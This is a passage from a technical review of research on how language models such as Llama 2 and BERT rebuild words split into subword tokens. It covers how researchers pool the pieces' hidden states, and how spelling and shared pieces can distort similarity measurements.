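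A test with capital cities avoids that problem. When country names were split in two, Llama 2 named the correct capital 88 per cent of the time. Removing random outputs lowered this to 74 per cent, and removing those that matched the country lowered it to 41 per cent. The rebuilt word therefore affects what the model can do next.

Attention must also find the right pieces. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) showed from GPT-2's weights alone that the model's first attention layer favours them. In one of the layer's parallel heads, the token most strongly linked to "iens", out of all 50,257, was "_sap" (as in "sapiens"), followed by "Al" (as in "Aliens"). Across the vocabulary, this head tended to favour pairs that often occur together. Other weights favour nearby positions. The same head connects "Jackson" to "Peter" and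 "Michael", so the mechanism is not limited to pieces of a single word. The weights do not explain how the model avoids merging neighbouring words that should stay separate.

### New vocabulary entries from hidden states

If a hidden state works as a word, it could also become a vocabulary entry. Kaplan and colleagues took a split word's hidden state from the earliest layer at which the model could repeat the word. They used linear maps fitted to the existing vocabulary to convert this state into an embedding and an unembedding vector, then briefly trained a correction while keeping the rest of the model fixed. This is one way to obtain a γ for words like "princess", which studies of the vocabulary have to leave out.

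The new entries worked well. On Arabic Wikipedia, Llama 2 predicted 53.5 per cent of tokens correctly with the old vocabulary and 53.2 per cent with the new one, but only 21.1 per cent when the new entries were averages of the pieces' vectors. Across three sets of text, the expanded vocabulary reduced the number of tokens by 10.5 to 14.5 per cent.

Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, extended the method to fourteen languages, mainly using the model Qwen3-30B. Entries based on hidden states beat averages for most languages in non-Latin scripts, but averages did best for languages in the Latin alphabet. The method also did poorly in languages the model does not officially support, probably because its hidden states for them are weaker.

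Mehta and colleagues found that models often build words in stages. For example, the tokeniser splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The model could already repeat "Lay" from the hidden state at "ay" in layer 1, and "Layla" from the hidden state at "la" in layer 5. A hidden state in the middle of a word can therefore represent a different word or name, and a researcher who reads it would measure the wrong meaning.

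### Moving parts of one word into another

The studies so far locate the process only roughly. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested which components cause it. They took 8,933 English words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B and artificially split each one into pieces. They measured success by canonicity, the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the split word's last piece and the hidden state of the whole word. Both hidden states were taken from layer 30 of 32, just before the model's final adjustments for predicting the next token.

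Canonicity reflects behaviour as well as geometry. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top prediction for the next token was the same as for the whole word 78 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent in the lowest fifth. The same word can fall at either extreme:

| Word | Successful split | Canonicity | Failed split | Canonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | sh, own | 0.96 | show, n | 0.29 |
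| median | med, ian | 0.92 | media, n | 0.26 |
| gender | g, ender | 0.98 | ge, nder | 0.36 |

These words have some of the largest differences, but they show that a grammatically sensible split can fail. When "shown" was split into "show" and "n", the model predicted "ights" next, as if the "n" had begun the word "nights".

Busigin and Pinter used activation patching to find the components that rebuild words from their pieces. They ran the model on a successful and a failed split, copied one component's output from the successful run into the failed one, and let the model finish. They then measured how close the resulting hidden state was to that of the successful word. For example, the model successfully combines "po" and "or" into "poor", but fails to combine "err" and "or" into "error". If copying one output from the first run into the second produces a hidden state like that of "poor",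 that output must carry information the model uses to build "poor".

The two types of word pair help separate the effects of attention from those of the feed-forward network. "Po-or" and "err-or" have the same last piece, so any difference at that position must have come through attention. "Fo-lder" and "fo-od" have the same first piece, so attention has almost the same information to pass on. There were more than 6,000 pairs of each type. The table shows how much of the gap between the failed and successful runs patching closed.

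| Pairs | Example | Attention, layer 1 | Feed-forward network, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| same last piece | po-or, err-or | 53% | 28% (layer 2) |
| same first piece | fo-lder, fo-od | 1% | 53% (layer 1) |

In the first row, copying the attention output raised the average similarity to the successful word from 0.44 to 0.69, where complete success would have been 0.91. It also raised agreement with that word's top next-token prediction from 3.5 to 27.6 per cent. Copying from an unrelated word had almost no effect. The improvement is not just what attention does between any two tokens, because when Busigin and Pinter applied the same patch to pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", it closed 6 per cent of the gap, compared with 51 per cent for split words on the same measure.

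They conclude that attention at layer 1 passes on information about the first piece, and that the feed-forward network combines this information with the last piece. Three attention heads accounted for most of the attention effect. Their output is only weakly aligned with the whole word's embedding (mean cosine 0.053), so attention alone does not rebuild the word. Switching off the feed-forward network at layer 1 reduced canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78.

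The evidence for the feed-forward stage is less specific. In "fo-lder" and "fo-od", the copied output could carry the combined word or only information about "lder" that later layers combine with "fo". Switching off the feed-forward network at layer 0 did about as much damage as switching it off at layer 1, so layer 1 is not the only one that matters.

Busigin and Pinter also disagree with Kaplan and colleagues' description of the feed-forward network as retrieving a stored word from memory. When Busigin and Pinter gradually increased the strength of the network's output at layer 1, canonicity rose smoothly, which they say rules out looking up a discrete entry. However, an average over many words can rise smoothly even if individual words switch abruptly at different strengths. Both groups agree that the last piece comes to represent the word, which matters more for measurements of meaning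 than this dispute.

### Longer words and other models

Models need more layers to rebuild words that are split into more pieces. Busigin and Pinter copied the entire hidden state at the last piece, one layer at a time, and recorded the layer at which this closed 80 per cent of the gap. In Llama 2 7B, with pairs of words that differed only in the first piece, this was layer 2 for two-piece words, layer 5 for three-piece words and layer 6 for six-piece words. The distance from the differing piece to the last piece also matters, since layer 3 was enough for three-piece words that differed only in the middle piece.

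The middle pieces seem to pass information along. When the researchers disrupted the hidden states at these positions, canonicity at the last piece fell, even though the middle pieces were the same in both words. In five-piece words, each position mattered for two or three layers, starting about one layer later than the position before it. Disrupting all the middle positions at once reduced canonicity by up to 9 per cent in three-piece words and 21 per cent in five-piece words.

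The two stages appeared in all twelve models tested, but at different depths. The models differed mainly in how they represent word order. Some use rotary position encoding, which lets attention depend directly on the distance between two tokens. Older models such as GPT-2 learn a separate vector for each absolute position. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which reduces attention as the distance between tokens grows. The table shows the first layer at which the hidden state closed 80 per cent of the gap.

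| Position encoding | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rotary | 6, including Llama 2 and Gemma 2 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| learned absolute positions | 5, including GPT-2 XL | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Model size does not explain the pattern, and neither does the tokeniser, since GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokeniser but has rotary encoding and needs only layer 1 to rebuild a two-piece word. Busigin and Pinter suggest that models with absolute positions first have to work out which tokens are next to each other. They have not tested this, and comparing twelve existing models that differ in many ways cannot establish the cause. The table does show that the first layer only begins the process in models with absolute positions, so research on GPT-2's first layer covers only the start of it.

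### Why the reported layers differ

Earlier work placed detokenisation in the "early to middle" layers, while Busigin and Pinter emphasise layer 1. The results for Llama 2 7B are compatible, because they measure different things:

| Measurement | Words | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the previous piece is first unusually high | naturally split | 1–2 |
| Copied attention output has its largest effect | artificially split in two | 1 |
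| Copied hidden state closes 80% of the gap | artificially split in two to six | 2–6 |
| The model can best repeat the word from the hidden state | naturally split | 5–7 |
| The classifier best separates words from non-words | naturally split | 13 |
| The hidden state is most often closest to the word's embedding | artificially split in two to five | 15 |

Patching detects information as soon as later layers can use it. After a copy at layer 2, the model still has most of its layers left to turn that information into a vector like the whole word's. Matching a hidden state to an embedding works only once that vector is finished, and only if it resembles the model's input. For short words, the crucial transfer happens at layer 1, but a researcher who reads the hidden state directly may not find a clear word vector until several layers later.

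A model's early layers indicate whether it will succeed in rebuilding a word. Busigin and Pinter subtracted the average hidden state of the least canonical fifth of splits from that of the most canonical fifth. In Llama 2 7B, the resulting direction at layer 2 separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 would be chance. When the words appeared in Wikipedia sentences, a newly fitted direction reached 0.97. The original direction reached 0.91 on new words in sentences.

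These figures overstate how well the probe would work on all splits, since it was never tested on the middle three-fifths. The researchers kept all splits of the same word together when they divided the data, but different words with the same last piece could still appear on both sides. The probe may therefore have partly learned that certain endings, such as a lone "n", tend to fail.

### Recovering words from single characters

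The most extreme way to split a word is into single characters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions split this way and looked for the usual tokens in the models' hidden states. They counted a token as recovered if its embedding was among the five best matches at any position in the question. The table shows the range over four question-answering tests.

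| Model | Tokens recovered in the best layer | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96–97% | 4–8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51–55% | 2–9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56–71% | 31–36 |

All three models rebuilt many tokens, but the number recovered in a model's best layer did not predict how much accuracy it lost. Qwen recovered the fewest tokens but lost little accuracy, while Llama recovered more and lost accuracy on about a third of all answers. Yang and colleagues argue that words must be recovered early to be useful, and Llama recovered most of its tokens only in later layers. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models recovered more tokens in early layers and lost less accuracy.

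To test whether the models need the recovered words, the researchers removed each word's direction from the hidden states at its characters, in every layer from a chosen one onward. Accuracy fell substantially when they started at an early layer, but hardly at all when they started at a late one. One would expect this if the models used the words early on, but starting early also means intervening in more layers. In the main experiment, the researchers did not compare the effect with that of removing random directions.

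Blocking attention between characters of the same word in the first five layers also reduced recovery in every model. Longer tokens were usually harder to recover, most clearly in Qwen, where the share recovered fell from 86 per cent for two-character tokens to 39 per cent for those of five or more characters. Recovery was similar when the researchers split words at random instead of into single characters, which suggests that models use related processes for many kinds of unusual split.

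### The limit of artificial splits

When a word is split artificially, the model also has a vector for the whole word, so a researcher can measure how close the rebuilt version comes to it. Llama 2 has no such vector for a naturally split word such as "northeastern". Busigin and Pinter had to exclude these words, and they state that their method cannot show whether the same two-stage process applies to them. Fewer than 3 per cent of the 338,850 candidates in their word lists are single tokens in Llama 2, so this excluded most of the candidates.

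Artificially split words differ from naturally split ones in ways that could affect the results. Single-token words are mostly common, but "shown" rarely, if ever, appears as "sh" and "own" in the training data. "Northeastern" was split into the same four pieces every time it appeared in that form, so the model could learn that combination. But many naturally split words are rare, which gives the model fewer examples to learn from. Results from artificial splits could therefore make detokenisation look harder or easier than it normally is. The success rates of 93.2 and 77.4 per cent in Kaplan and colleagues' study don't show which, because they come from different tests.

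A vector built from a word's pieces can be close to the whole word's vector even when the model has not combined the pieces. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, ran six models on the two halves of a word separately and added the resulting hidden states. They then fitted a linear map on some words and tested whether it turned the sums for other words into the right whole-word vectors. In Gemma 2 this often worked throughout the layers, even though the model had processed the halves separately. In Llama 3 it worked moderately well for the embeddings and hardly at all in later layers. When Llama 3 processed both halves together, the match became strong in the middle layers. This difference between separate and joint processing in Llama 3 is better evidence that a model actively combines the pieces than the high scores in Gemma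 2.

Models probably also combine the pieces of naturally split words at the last position, in fairly early layers. The evidence for this includes token erasure, the early rise in attention, GPT-2's weights and the model's ability to repeat a word from one vector. These findings do not show that the combined vector is as good as the one the word would have had as a single token, or that it has the same position in the space.

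### Which layer and position to read

In a model that reads from left to right, the last piece of a split word is the natural place to look for a representation of the whole word. The vector at an earlier piece cannot represent the whole word unless the context has already made the word predictable, and it may represent a shorter word instead, like "Lay" in "Layla". Researchers can also pool the vectors of several pieces, for example by averaging them.

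Choosing the layer takes more care, because the model has to combine the pieces of a split word before it can represent the whole word. In Llama 2, "fish" is a single token with its own vector from the start, while the last piece of "salmon" is "mon". Comparing them at layer 0 or 1 partly compares a word with a fragment. Split words could then seem less similar to "fish" than they should, or similar to each other because they end in the same piece. A probe trained on these hidden states could learn to separate split from unsplit words, and the result could be mistaken for a difference in meaning.

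Later layers increasingly represent the next token and include more of the surrounding text, so reading as late as possible does not solve this. In Llama 2 7B, layers from about 5 to 15 are a reasonable starting point, and the later layers in that range are safer for words split into many pieces. These numbers don't transfer directly to other models. GPT-2 XL needed layer 17 of 48 to close 80 per cent of the gap for four-piece words, and BLOOM needed layer 17 of 30. Halfway through the layers was enough in the other eleven models, so Nava and Wyart probably read their hidden states deep enough for the models to have combined the pieces of single words. Even at a suitable layer, the model will have failed to combine the pieces of some words, and the vectors for those words may still mainly represent the last piece.

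## Getting one vector for a split word

To compare "salmon" with "fish", a researcher needs one vector for each word. In each layer, Llama 2 has one hidden state for "fish" but several for "salmon", one per piece. In models that process text from left to right, the last piece's hidden state usually represents the whole word, but this sometimes fails, and many researchers average the hidden states of all the pieces instead. The choice of method can change which words look similar.

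### Pooling rules and their assumptions

Suppose a word has m pieces with hidden states h₁, …, h_m in one layer. Piece i has nᵢ characters, and the whole word has n.

| Rule | Vector for the word | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| First piece | h₁ | The first hidden state already reflects the rest of the word |
| Last piece | h_m | The model has combined the pieces at the last position by this layer |
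| Longest piece | h_j, where n_j is the largest | The longest piece carries most of the meaning |
| Mean | (h₁ + … + h_m) / m | All pieces matter equally |
| Length-weighted mean | (n₁h₁ + … + n_m h_m) / n | Longer pieces matter more, in proportion to their length |

Llama 2's pieces of "northeastern" ("_n", "ort", "he" and "astern") have 1, 3, 2 and 6 letters. The mean gives each piece a weight of 0.25, while the length-weighted mean gives "astern" 0.5 and "_n" 0.08. Some researchers add the pieces' vectors instead of averaging them. This does not change the cosine between two words, but the summed vector tends to be longer for words with more pieces, and a probe could use this difference in length.

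A researcher also has to decide what text to put the word in. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, compared several options for 5,000 nouns in eight left-to-right models. For one of them, they collected 50 sentences containing each word w and averaged the results:

e(w) = (1/50) Σ h(w, cᵢ),

where h(w, cᵢ) is the word's hidden state in sentence cᵢ. For another, they used the fixed prompt "What is the meaning of the word …?". If a word had several pieces, they took the mean of the pieces.

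Averaging over sentences assumes that they fairly sample the word's uses, and it blends the senses of an ambiguous word. A fixed prompt treats all words alike but gives the model no clue about which sense is meant. In a left-to-right model, only earlier text can affect a word's hidden state, so a definition must come before the word to have any effect. The hidden state may then reflect the wording of the definition rather than what the model has learned about the word.

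### How pooling can create similarity

Suppose two words have unrelated stems with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0. Both words end in the same piece, which has the vector (1, 1). The means are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and their cosine is

(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.25 = 0.8.

The two words now look very similar only because they share a piece. With the same vectors, the first-piece rule gives a cosine of 0 and the last-piece rule gives 1. If the stems have six letters and the ending has two, the length-weighted mean gives 0.47. Some of this similarity could be legitimate if the ending has a meaning, as "-ology" does, but many of the endings a tokeniser produces have none.

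The example assumes that the shared piece has the same vector in both words. This is true of embeddings, but in later layers the hidden state at a shared ending also depends on the stem before it. A shared beginning is a bigger problem in a left-to-right model, because the hidden state there cannot depend on what follows. If Llama 2 reads "basalt" and "basil" in the same context, its hidden states at "bas" are identical in every layer. The first-piece rule therefore gives the two words a cosine of exactly 1, and the mean includes the same "bas" vector for both. Shared pieces may also affect a model's answers. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) cites evidence that language models overrate the similarity of items that share a token.

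Averaging can raise similarity even between words with no pieces in common. Hidden states often share a large common component, whatever the token. If this component makes up a fraction s of each vector's squared length and the rest is unrelated, two means of m pieces have an expected cosine of about

s / (s + (1 − s)/m).

With s = 0.2, the cosine is 0.2 for two single-token words and 0.5 for two words of four pieces each, because averaging shrinks the unrelated parts of the vectors but not the part they share. Schiekiera and colleagues subtracted the average vector of all their words before calculating cosines, which should remove most of this effect. The subtraction would not fully remove a component that only split words share.

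### The SPLIT-SIM study

Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, measured how splitting affects similarity scores in BERT and related models. They built a new dataset, SPLIT-SIM, because existing collections of word pairs were little use for this. In SimLex-999, a standard test, BERT's tokeniser keeps both words whole in 96 per cent of the pairs. SPLIT-SIM has about 100,000 pairs of English nouns and verbs. BERT's tokeniser splits neither word in a third of them, one word in another third, and both in the rest. To get a vector for each word, they averaged its hidden states over ten sentences.

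The reference scores come from WordNet rather than from human ratings. Wu–Palmer similarity compares the depth of two senses in the hierarchy with the depth of the most specific category that includes both:

similarity = 2 × depth(shared category) / (depth(sense 1) + depth(sense 2)).

For example, "accordion" and "guitar" score 0.80. On four existing datasets, the measure's correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.64 for nouns and from 0.10 to 0.50 for verbs, so the verb results below are less reliable.

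The table shows how well BERT's cosines matched the WordNet scores. The figures are Spearman correlations, which are 1 if two measures rank the pairs in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Words | Neither split | One split, mean | Both split, mean | Both split, length-weighted | Both split, longest piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns with one sense | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
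| Verbs with one sense | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Nouns with several senses | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Verbs with several senses | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Averaging the vectors of a word's pieces worked best overall, and using only the longest piece worked much worse. Correlations were usually lower when words were split, except for nouns with several senses.

Split words are also rarer, so Garí Soler and colleagues repeated the test with words from a narrow range of frequencies. For nouns with one sense, BERT's correlation still fell from 0.52 when neither word was split to 0.44 when both were. They conclude that splitting harms the representation of many words. They also tested CharacterBERT, a version of BERT that builds one vector per word from its characters instead of splitting the word. On the same pairs, its correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.47, so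 most of BERT's drop on these nouns may come from the words themselves rather than from the splitting.

The position of a split may also matter. BERT's tokeniser cuts "saltshaker" into "salts", "##hak" and "##er", which breaks up the root "shake". For pairs of split nouns with several senses, BERT's correlation was 0.52 when the roots were intact and 0.38 when at least one was broken. CharacterBERT, which doesn't split words, had correlations of 0.36 and 0.41, so the position of the cut probably did matter for BERT. For verbs with several senses, both models had lower correlations when a root was broken (0.32 against 0.48 for BERT, and 0.30 against 0.54 for CharacterBERT), so that gap probably has little to do with tokenisation.

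The researchers expected BERT to do worse on words split into more pieces, but it sometimes did better. Among pairs of split nouns with one sense, the correlation was 0.37 for pairs with up to five pieces in total and 0.49 for pairs with more. For verbs with one sense it rose from 0.35 to 0.51, but it did not improve for words with several senses. The gains are surprising because words with more pieces were more often cut in the wrong places.

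One possible reason is that BERT's first piece is often the least useful, and its share of the mean shrinks as the number of pieces grows. For simple nouns with one sense, leaving out the first piece gave better results than leaving out the last. But for nouns with several senses and many pieces, leaving out the first piece was much worse (0.26 against 0.45). The test also compares different words rather than different splits of the same word, so words with many pieces may just be easier for BERT. Similarly, rarer nouns with one sense did better than more common ones (0.47 against 0.42 when both words were split). Sentences also helped, as these last two figures fell to 0.29 and 0.28 without them.

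### Why averages over mixed pairs mislead

Pairs of split words had higher cosines than other pairs in SPLIT-SIM, even though Garí Soler and colleagues had balanced the WordNet scores across the three types. A cosine that is high for two whole words may be ordinary for two split ones. An invented example shows what happens when a researcher combines them:

| Reference similarity | Cosine if neither word is split | Cosine if both are split |
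|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Within each column, the cosines rank the pairs perfectly, so the correlation is 1. For all six pairs together it is 0.48, because the least similar split pair has a higher cosine than the most similar whole pair. The same effect appears in the real data. For nouns with one sense, BERT's correlation was 0.38 over all pairs, lower than for any of the three types separately. This is partly because the separate figures use the best layer for each type.

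Mixing types can also make a model look better than it is. If a study's related words are mostly split and its unrelated words are mostly whole, the higher cosines between split words will look like knowledge of meaning. This could easily happen with a category of technical terms, such as drug names.

The error can be large when the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In one test, the researchers set the cosine threshold using whole words. When they applied it to split words, BERT correctly classified only 18 of the 97 pairs in which the meanings differed. Averaging pieces can't fully explain the higher cosines in SPLIT-SIM, because CharacterBERT also gave higher cosines to the pairs of words that BERT splits. Rare words may have similar vectors for other reasons.

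### From BERT to models that read left to right

BERT reads in both directions, so the hidden state at any piece can reflect the whole word, but the choice of piece still affects the results. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, compared nine pooling rules in multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, which also reads in both directions. When they trained probes to identify the grammatical case of Finnish nouns from multilingual BERT, accuracy was 33.0 per cent with the first piece and 90.7 per cent with the last. They also trained a small network to set the weights for an average of the pieces, and it gave the last piece the highest weight for more than 80 per cent of words. *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) likewise found that the last piece did better than the mean on grammatical tasks, with 82.6 per cent against 75.3 per cent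 in the model mT5.

These tasks favour the last piece because many languages, including Finnish, put grammatical information at the end of a word. The stem usually carries more of the meaning, so the results do not show that the last piece is best for semantic similarity. The SPLIT-SIM results do not show whether it is, because Garí Soler and colleagues did not test the last piece on its own.

Findings about the first piece's vector in BERT do not apply to Llama or Gemma, where that vector cannot reflect the rest of the word. Findings about the mean apply only partly, because the mean includes vectors that cannot reflect the whole word.

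Antall and Saha (2026), in *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, provide a formula that makes the trade-off clearer. They treat each piece's hidden state as the ideal vector for the word plus a fixed offset bᵢ and random noise. The noise has variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between pieces. The expected squared error of the first piece, minus that of the mean, is then

(b₁² − b̄²) + σ²(1 − ρ)(m − 1)/m,

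where b̄ is the average offset. The first term compares the systematic errors, and the second is the noise that averaging removes. The same formula works for the last piece if b_m replaces b₁. Suppose a left-to-right model reads a word of two pieces. The first piece has an offset of 1 because the model has not yet seen the rest, and the last has an offset of 0. The last piece's error minus the mean's is

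−0.25 + σ²(1 − ρ)/2.

The last piece is better than the mean if σ²(1 − ρ) is below 0.5, and worse if it is above. So the last piece is not always the best choice, even if it is the only one that reflects the whole word.

Antall and Saha compared using the first piece's vector with using the mean of all the pieces' vectors to find names in Amharic text. In small models trained from scratch, the mean raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by up to 13.4 points. It also reversed the study's main comparison. Tokenisers based on word roots scored slightly but not significantly below BPE when the first piece was used, and 7 to 9 points above it when the mean was used. In two large pretrained models, the pooling rule changed the score by less than one point. All these models are encoders, and recognising names is not a test of word meaning, so the numbers do not apply directly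 to Llama or Gemma. But the results show that an apparent difference between tokenisers can depend on how researchers pool the pieces.

### Do the pieces add up to the word?

Peng and colleagues studied left-to-right models directly, comparing whole words with the sum of their separately processed halves. They tested six models from five families: Llama (versions 3 and 3.1), Aya Expanse, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Falcon. They chose 3,432 English words that all six tokenisers keep whole and that can also be cut into two existing tokens, such as "limit" into "li" and "mit".

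Their linear map came from Procrustes analysis, which looks for the rotation or reflection W that brings one set of vectors X as close as possible to another set Y:

minimise ‖WX − Y‖, where W leaves all lengths and angles unchanged.

They fitted W on 2,745 words and tested it on the other 687, counting a success if the nearest whole-word vector belonged to the right word. Adding the pieces worked better than multiplying them or taking their absolute difference. A sum points in the same direction as a mean, so this result also applies to mean pooling. The models showed three patterns across their layers:

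| Models | Match between added pieces and whole words |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2, Aya Expanse | high throughout |
| Qwen2.5, Falcon | high in early layers, lower in late ones |
| Llama 3, Llama 3.1 | moderate for the embeddings, then very low |

Versions of the models without instruction tuning showed the same patterns, so the differences probably arise in pretraining. Peng and colleagues suspect that the training data causes them, but the developers have not published enough detail to test this.

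The match improved in all six models, including the Llama models, when they processed both pieces together. Averaging pieces that a model has processed separately therefore seems unsafe in Llama. However, the second piece can reflect the whole word when both are processed together, so the improvement may come mostly or entirely from that piece, which Peng and colleagues did not test alone.

A good match after rotation shows that the pooled vectors are arranged in much the same way as the whole-word vectors. Before the rotation, though, the two sets may point in different directions, so a good match doesn't mean that a pooled vector can be compared directly with a whole word's vector. The result supports comparing "salmon" with another split word more than with "fish", which is a whole word.

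Peng and colleagues also trained probes to test what information the sums contain. One was trained to distinguish root words, such as "dog", from words made of smaller meaningful parts, such as "prepared" and "hotpot". Its F1 score was above 80 per cent in every model, compared with about 56 per cent for random guessing, and whole-word vectors did only slightly better. Peng and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the sums preserve semantic content, even in Llama, where the geometry did not match. But the probe could also use spelling, because words with several parts often end in "-ed" or "-ive", and a piece that includes such an ending may be enough to identify them.

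The other probe predicted the number of letters in a word. Both sums and whole-word vectors did far better than random guessing, which was right about 3.5 per cent of the time. Accuracy was highest in the early layers, fell in the middle and partly recovered at the end, and the models fell into the same three groups according to how it changed across layers. The success with sums is not surprising, because if each piece's vector encodes the piece's length linearly, adding the vectors also adds the lengths. The probe therefore shows that information about form survives pooling, but not that the model has combined the pieces into a word.

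### Last piece or mean in current models

Researchers still disagree about which rule to use. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used the last piece's vector for all 25 of their models, though they acknowledge this may not be best for left-to-right models. Schiekiera and colleagues used the mean of the pieces' vectors.

Recent comparisons on longer texts mostly favour some form of averaging. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 19 rules on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral, with passages of mostly 300 to 500 tokens. It used probes to detect 17 properties, such as an academic tone. The best rule, which combines windows of tokens, had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. The gap was larger for properties of medium difficulty (0.04 to 0.11). The plain mean was also among the best rules, and the first token was among the worst.

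Other studies found similar problems with the last token. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026) uses sentence vectors to judge transcripts. In that study, Qwen3.5-27B scored 59 per cent with the last token and at least 74 per cent with every other rule. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that, for descriptions of colours, the last token could be unstable in left-to-right models. Taking the mean gave similar results to taking the largest value of each coordinate.

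None of these studies tests single split words, and there is good reason to expect different results for them. The last token of a passage is often a full stop or an unimportant word, and its hidden state is mainly used to predict what comes next. The last piece of a split word completes the word, and predicting the rest of the sentence depends on that word's meaning.

*Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on Llama-based models to identify the semantic class of drug groups from the hidden states at their names. Probes on the sum of the hidden states across a name's tokens were almost perfect, while probes on individual tokens did much worse. The paper concludes that the meaning is distributed across the tokens. But the sum also reflects which tokens the name contains and how many, so a probe might recognise the names themselves rather than what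 they mean.

The best rule may also differ from word to word. If a model rebuilds the word from its pieces, the hidden state at the last piece is a good choice, and averaging it with those at earlier pieces would probably give a worse vector. But when the model fails to rebuild the word, as Busigin and Pinter found with "show" and "n", the last piece would misrepresent it, while a mean would at least include the hidden state at "show".

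## Spelling, length and shared pieces as rival causes of similarity

When a split word's vector is the average of its pieces' vectors, two words can have similar vectors just because they share a piece. Single-token words avoid that problem, but even their vectors contain information about spelling, length and sound. Two such words could therefore have similar vectors partly because they look or sound alike, whatever they mean.

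### Letters in token vectors

A model that processes " cat" as one token is not given its letters, but Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, showed that token embeddings still contain information about them. For each letter of the alphabet, they trained a small neural network, or probe, to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contains that letter. Half the tokens contained the letter, and no lemma appeared in both the training and the test data. They reported an F1 score of 93.7 with embeddings from GPT-J, an open model from 2021, compared with 48.4 for random vectors. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, point out that the GPT-J score seems to apply only to the letter "z". Their own probe was 88.0 per cent accurate over all letters.

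Token length explains part of this success. A long token is more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can beat chance just by detecting long tokens. When Sato and Sasano matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter, accuracy fell to 84.0 per cent for GPT-J and from 79.4 to 75.5 per cent for GPT-2.

Grammar also helps a probe predict which letters a token contains. Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that about 12 per cent of English words contain a "y", but 85 per cent of adverbs do. Their probe for "y" was most confident about "lly", " selectively", " subtly" and " mechanically". But a probe that received only grammatical categories scored 61.2 at best, so grammar explains only some of the result. They suggest that models also learn letters because tokenisers split related strings in different ways. For example, GPT models read " dictionary" as one token but split the misspelling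 "dicionary" into "d", "icion" and "ary". Knowing the letters would help a model connect the two spellings.

Sato and Sasano tested possible causes by training small models on altered text. The table shows how often their probe was right; chance accuracy is 50 per cent.

| Training text | BPE tokens | Whole words as tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| A fixed random string in place of each token | 53.8% | 50.0% |
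| A new random letter in place of every letter | 58.2% | 50.0% |

With whole words as tokens, the probe's accuracy fell to chance once spelling no longer correlated with meaning and grammar. With BPE, the probe still detected letters when the training text was gibberish, because the tokeniser's merges leave patterns in the text. If it merges "b" and "c" early, for example, a token ending in "b" will seldom come before one starting with "c" in the same word, since the tokeniser will already have joined those letters. With a tokeniser designed to study this effect, accuracy on random letters reached 62.4 per cent. It fell to 50.1 per cent when the researchers replaced the tokens at random, which destroyed the patterns. A tokeniser can therefore put spelling information into a model's vectors even when the text has no meaning.

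Current models also store spelling. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They put each word in a neutral sentence, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence", and trained linear probes on the hidden states at the word's own tokens. Their baseline was the best prediction from the word's length and its unordered set of letters. For a word's last letter, the probes beat this baseline by 31 percentage points on average. The embeddings alone accounted for 73 per cent of that advantage, and for just over half of the advantage for the first letter. Probes for word length did no better than a prediction from the set of letters, but the vectors may still contain information about length, since longer words usually have more different letters.

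Researchers disagree about whether embeddings encode spelling linearly. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) used a non-linear probe because a linear classifier could not extract letters from the embeddings. The disagreement matters because projecting vectors away from a direction removes only linearly encoded information.

A successful probe also doesn't show that spelling affects similarity scores much. A probe can detect a weak signal in a few directions, while cosine similarity depends on the whole vector. If a shared spelling component made up 1 per cent of each vector's squared length and the rest was unrelated, it would raise the cosine from 0 to only 0.01.

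### Sound, and the problem of counting tokens

A language model can learn something about pronunciation from spelling, poems and dictionaries. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, trained linear probes to detect rhymes, using 200 pairs of rhyming words whose last three letters differ, such as "night" and "kite", and 200 pairs that do not rhyme. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe a fifth of the way through the layers was right 79.8 per cent of the time. Putting slashes between the letters, which forced the model to read them one at a time, raised this to 85.1 per cent.

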